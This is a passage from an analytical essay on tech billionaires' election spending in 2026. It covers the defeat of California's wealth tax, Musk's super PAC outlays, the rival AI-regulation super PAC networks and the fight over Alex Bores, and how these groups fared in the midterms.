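Voters rejected the wealth tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent, according to the count Hwang (2026) reported a week after the election in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and can be repealed only by another popular vote. Tech billionaires had put it on the ballot, and billionaires provided most of the money for it, $159 million, according to Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026) in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*. The campaign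 for the measure advertised it as a way to protect voters' pensions and retirement accounts.

This is wealth defense as Winters describes it, except that the billionaires had to win over the public as well as hire professionals. The campaign did not need a populist politician. Its most important ally was Gavin Newsom, the state's Democratic governor, who argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax payments. Firefighters' and police unions promoted Proposition 42. Thiel, Trump's longtime ally, was on the same side as Larsen, a Harris donor.

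It is less certain that the money decided the result. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reported that observers credited both the spending and the prominent Democrats who opposed the tax. In the same election, Californians extended a higher rate on incomes above about $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million. Those measures may have passed because opponents spent far less against them, but people may also find a tax on income easier to accept than one on assets. The difference was worth a lot of money to the billionaires, because most of their wealth never appears on an income tax return.

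## How united tech leaders are, and what their election money bought

Thiel and Larsen both opposed California's billionaire tax, but tech leaders funded opposing campaigns in the 2026 fight over AI rules. All three positions on technocracy assume that tech leaders share an aim. If they don't, evidence about Musk or Andreessen may be a poor guide to what the others want.

### What founders believed before the tech right

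The largest survey of founders' politics is the 2019 one that Farrell cited to show how founders and populists differ on trade and immigration. David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra published it in the *American Journal of Political Science*, comparing the answers of more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies with those of campaign donors, ordinary citizens and students.

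The founders combined opinions that rarely go together among the rich. Like Democratic donors, most wanted higher taxes on high earners, more help for the poor and liberal laws on social questions, and they supported free trade even more than those donors did. But their views on regulation, especially of employers and new products, were similar to those of Republican donors. Few were libertarians, since only about a quarter wanted a government that did little besides policing and defense. Computer science students already leaned the same way on regulation, which suggests that founders didn't oppose it only to protect their companies.

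These opinions don't fit technocracy or wealth defense well, because a technocrat would not normally dislike regulators and someone defending a fortune would not normally want higher taxes. But the average founder does not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on elections, so the survey is weak evidence about the few who do.

### Donors in 2024 and 2026

A few donors can make an industry look more united than it is. In 2024 Musk gave more than $291 million to Trump and other Republicans, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). Other wealthy tech figures supported Harris. Netflix's co-founder Reed Hastings gave $7 million to a group backing her, and *The New York Times* reported that Bill Gates had privately given about $50 million. Even Horowitz, who had endorsed Trump in July, told his staff in October that he and his wife would also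 donate to groups supporting Harris, a friend of theirs.

Musk's share was larger still in 2026. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that he gave $445.6 million by October 14. He gave about $41 million more around the election, which brings the total to the $486 million in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. CNBC's total is $515 million, according to *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026). State races probably account for the difference. *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that *The New York Times* included state filings when it counted $474 million just before the election. Adding the last $41 million gives $515 million. Musk's super PAC returned $20 million to him afterward.

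By either count, Musk spent about twice as much as all the cryptocurrency and AI super PACs combined. Most of his money went to his own turnout operation and the main Republican fund for Senate races, so he was paying to help Republicans win. The industry groups instead gave to candidates of both parties who might support their position on one issue.

### Engineering solutions without populism

Some tech donors share Musk's belief that government builds too little and too slowly, but want nothing to do with his populist allies. Many of them support the abundance movement, which takes its name from *Abundance* (2025), a book by journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Klein and Thompson argue that liberals added so many reviews, lawsuits and consultations to public projects that the projects stall. For example, California voters approved money for a high-speed railway in 2008, but no trains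 run on it yet. They propose removing some of these obstacles and giving agencies more skilled staff.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced a $120 million fund for such work in March 2025. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, also contributed.

Abundance is closer to the weak form of technocracy than DOGE was. Elected politicians would still decide to build the railway, and expert officials would have more freedom to get it built. Klein and Thompson want those officials to be more capable, whereas DOGE drove many of them out. Klein and Thompson also blame liberals' rules more than a corrupt elite, which makes their argument hard to sell as populism. In May 2025 the progressive group Demand Progress released a poll in which about 56 percent of voters said a populist message about corporate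 power would make them more likely to support a candidate, compared with 44 percent for an abundance message. Demand Progress opposes the abundance movement and wrote both messages, so the poll may overstate the populist message's advantage.

These donors want a government that engineers would admire, and they are seeking it through think tanks and the Democratic Party. That weakens the claim that populism is tech leaders' natural route to power.

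### Two AI networks with opposite aims

The AI industry's super PACs copied Fairshake, the network that cryptocurrency companies built for the 2024 election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model. A group raises an enormous sum and publicizes it, then spends heavily against a few politicians who want strict rules and rewards friendly ones in both parties. If this works, other politicians avoid the subject, and the group never has to spend most of its money.

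Leading the Future began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single national AI law that overrides state laws. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its executives are also major donors to Fairshake (Duong, 2026).

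Public First started months later to oppose Leading the Future. Public First wants binding safety rules for the most advanced AI, and its money comes largely from people at Anthropic. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, but Sledge reports that the company barred it from spending the money on elections. Amodei gave $1 million himself. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

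Gage adds a separate camp of "AI populists", made up of two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. AI workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors fund both. The groups care more about who controls AI than about catastrophic accidents, and they want to make the industry's money a liability for any candidate who benefits from it.

By November 6, super PACs favoring rapid AI development had spent $27.9 million on federal races. Public First, its allies and the AI populists had together spent $44.4 million, which few people expected when Leading the Future was the only large AI fund. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million. Some of the money the network was counting on never came. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI's staff protested,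 according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026). Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, let it be known that he regretted contributing, and the network reported no new donations between July and September.

The split only partly matches the one between Trump's allies and his opponents. Andreessen backed Trump and Amodei backed Harris, but Conway, a Democrat, helped start Leading the Future. Larsen, another Harris donor, paid for a super PAC that supports AI regulation, while Ripple, the company he co-founded, has been one of Fairshake's main funders. He seems to want lighter rules for his own industry and stricter ones for AI.

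### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks fought their biggest battle in June 2026, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan. The district is so heavily Democratic that the primary winner almost certainly goes to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He has a master's degree in computer science and once worked at Palantir.

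Leading the Future chose Bores as its example and spent more than $8.1 million against him, over a quarter of its total spending on the 2026 elections. Its ads accused him of profiting from Palantir's work for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, and did not defend AI companies. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was one of the network's own donors. The ads appealed to Democrats' anger at ICE on behalf of investors who wanted to stop AI regulation. They are the clearest case in 2026 of tech owners using an unrelated grievance to hide their aims.

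Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores. Other groups brought the total supporting him to $19 million, according to Fortune (2026). Bores had more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but he lost to another assembly member, Micah Lasher.

After spending $8.1 million on the race, the Leading the Future network could say that it had kept a leading advocate of AI rules out of Congress. But the winner, Lasher, also supported regulation. He had campaigned on AI safety, and he told both companies in his victory speech, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you". By October he was calling for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

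It also wanted to frighten other politicians, but the evidence suggests that it failed. Bores said in his concession speech that "the example set here was not the one the AI oligarchs intended", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. His campaign had relied on money from executives and staff at one of the richest AI companies, so voters could reasonably have seen the race as a quarrel between oligarchs. Afterward both networks became cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

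### The results in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, flipping more than 40 House seats and taking Senate seats in states as Republican as Texas, Kansas and South Carolina. The writer Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counts about $250 million spent by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs over the election cycle, roughly $170 million of it by the cryptocurrency groups.

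| Donor or network | Amount spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $486 million to $515 million | 62 of the 106 candidates he backed won |
| Fairshake | $154.5 million | Won 74 of 74 races where its candidate was the favorite and 10 of 18 competitive ones |
| Leading the Future | About $28 million | Won in safe seats; lost the competitive general elections it entered |
| Public First | About $15 million on Bores alone | Its Democrats mostly won; its Republicans mostly lost |
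| AI populists | At least $5 million | All of their general-election targets lost |

Fairshake's worst defeat was in Ohio. In 2024 it claimed credit when Sherrod Brown, a Democratic critic of cryptocurrency, lost his Senate seat. Cryptocurrency groups spent $64 million to stop him from returning in 2026, but he won. Altogether, about half of Fairshake's money supported candidates who lost.

A Fairshake spokesman summarized the results differently, telling an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. The figure is accurate but not very informative. A donor who gives $150,000 to each of 90 candidates certain to win, and $60 million to one who loses, has a 99 percent success rate but has wasted most of the money. White's division between safe and competitive races is a better test, though 10 wins in 18 close races would be a respectable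 record if the money had been spread evenly among them.

The number of races the AI groups lost depends on which races qualify as competitive. Gage says Leading the Future lost the South Carolina Senate race and House races in Montana and North Carolina. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists the network's North Carolina spending as support in the Republican primary, which may explain part of the difference. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Republican Darline Graham. Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

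The AI populists opposed ten different candidates in November, including an Ohio Republican whom both groups targeted. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a very bad year for their party. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat who lost to a candidate further to the left.

Musk's candidates did badly where he spent most. He spent more than $200 million in Texas, where Republicans lost both the Senate race and the governor's office. Steinhorn (2026) says in *Elon Blew Half a Billion Dollars on Nothing* that Musk's candidates won only one of the 21 other races he spent heavily on. Porter cites the BBC's longer list of 106 candidates, which presumably includes many in safe seats.

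### What voters think of AI, data centers and billionaires

Polls help explain why AI companies' support became a burden for candidates in both parties. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Tech investors are divided over AI safety rules, but most Americans in both parties want them. Gallup found the same year that 80 percent of Americans, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, wanted such rules even if development slowed down.

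The parties differ more on whom to trust. Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Republicans' confidence may have come from having their own president in office, since their party was not offering much regulation.

The best evidence on data centers comes from votes. Voters sided with local opponents in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, almost 20 of them in Ohio, which Trump had carried three times. Somebody had already organized a campaign in these places, so they do not represent the whole country. In *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, published by In These Times, campaigners say that more than 77 percent of the voters they canvassed in northeastern Pennsylvania were worried about data centers. That figure is also a poor guide to national opinion, because the campaigners were looking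 for support.

Distrust of rich donors is just as widespread. About eight in ten Americans in both parties told Pew in 2023 that large donors had too much influence over Congress. In an AP-NORC poll in January 2025, as Musk was preparing to run DOGE, six in ten people said it was bad for a president to rely on billionaires for policy advice, and only about one in ten said it was good. Republicans were less opposed than Democrats, but only about a fifth of them approved.

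It is less clear how much any of this affected the vote for Congress. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. But people can name many major factors, and someone who already planned to vote Democratic might well include this one. Hashim, who writes about AI policy and welcomed the result, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

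### How much was the Democratic wave

A donor who backs Republicans in close races will lose most of them in a Democratic year, however good the ads are. Suppose a group supports ten Republicans who are each tied in the polls. It should expect to win about five races, but if the country votes four points more Democratic than the polls predicted, it could lose nearly all ten. Something close to this happened in 2026, when polls underestimated Democrats by a bit more than four points nationally (Yglesias, 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*).

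The cryptocurrency groups were especially exposed to Republican defeats. White (2026) calculated in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* that they spent $125.5 million helping Republicans and $45 million helping Democrats. Their losses may therefore reflect their support for Republicans more than voters' opposition to cryptocurrency.

Public First's record supports this reading. Its donors supported candidates of both parties with the same message about AI safety. The Democrats it backed won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California, while most of the Republicans it backed lost. Leading the Future wanted the opposite policy, but the Republicans it backed in close races lost too. If opinion on AI had been decisive, Public First's Republicans should have done noticeably better than Leading the Future's. There were too few races to rule out a smaller effect, and voters may not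 have known which network paid for which ads.

Gomez's defeat and the ballot measures are better evidence of a backlash, because the national swing toward Democrats can't explain why a Democrat lost to someone on his left or why voters in Republican counties rejected data centers. The New York primary was also among Democrats, but both leading candidates wanted AI rules.

Musk offered another defense of his spending when he told *The New York Times* that "maybe it would have been much worse without that". He could be right, since Paxton's loss alone doesn't show whether he would have lost by more without Musk's turnout campaign. Comparing places where Musk's canvassers worked with similar places where they did not would help show whether the campaign made a difference.

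### Did populism fail as a cover

By 2026 many voters were angry at tech owners, and candidates in both parties used populist language against them. Bores spoke of "AI oligarchs", as Bannon and Sanders had. The industry's alliance with Trump may have made this worse for it, because Democrats could attack the two together.

The results for Congress are weaker evidence, because voters may have punished Republicans for prices or the Iran war without thinking much about who had paid for the campaigns. The theory could also still be true despite one lost election, since tech leaders who successfully used populism as a cover in 2024 might already have gained contracts and tax cuts by 2026. But the results do rule out a version of the theory in which tech money and populist appeals together reliably win elections.

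Tech donors don't need populism to avoid talking about their own interests, either. Fairshake has rarely mentioned cryptocurrency in its ads, and it spent tens of millions of dollars helping Democrats. It can campaign on whatever issue moves voters in a district, so it is more flexible than an alliance with one movement, at least while voters don't know who is paying for the ads.

### Where money still worked

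Tech money did much better in primaries, when fewer people vote and party labels don't help them choose. White's *Election results* examines 88 seats. In 80 of them, the cryptocurrency and AI groups got the primary outcome they had paid for, and 72 percent of their primary money went to the winning side. Many of these candidates would have won anyway. In competitive primaries alone, cryptocurrency groups spent $48.5 million, and $30.8 million of it (64 percent) backed winners. That is still much better than their record in competitive general elections, where Fairshake lost three races out of four.

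A candidate who wins a primary in a safe seat can hold that seat for decades. The winning candidates Fairshake backed in 2026 included Democrats in Texas, Maryland and Georgia and Republicans in Alabama and Kentucky, so the industry will have allies in the new Congress whichever party controls it.

Political groups can also influence Congress with money they have left over after an election. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* that cryptocurrency groups had raised roughly $260 million and spent about $170 million of it. A member of Congress considering a cryptocurrency bill in 2027 knows that the remaining $90 million could pay for an opponent in 2028. White thinks this threat is weaker now that Brown has survived it. Hashim expects the threat from AI money to weaken too, and predicts a stronger safety law than the bipartisan draft of June 2026,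 though Trump would have to sign it.

A very large donor can influence a party even when its preferred candidates lose. *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes an expert on political spending who says big donors help set "the agenda and what types of issues we talk about". This is plausible for Musk, because Republicans will want his money again in 2028 and have few other donors who could replace it. This influence is weaker than the power to decide elections, since party leaders can take his money and still disappoint him, as Trump did over electric cars.

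Leading the Future has achieved less with its money. It still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028, but Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The network supported several candidates in safe seats that autumn, including Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. It spent $200,000 on him even though he co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.
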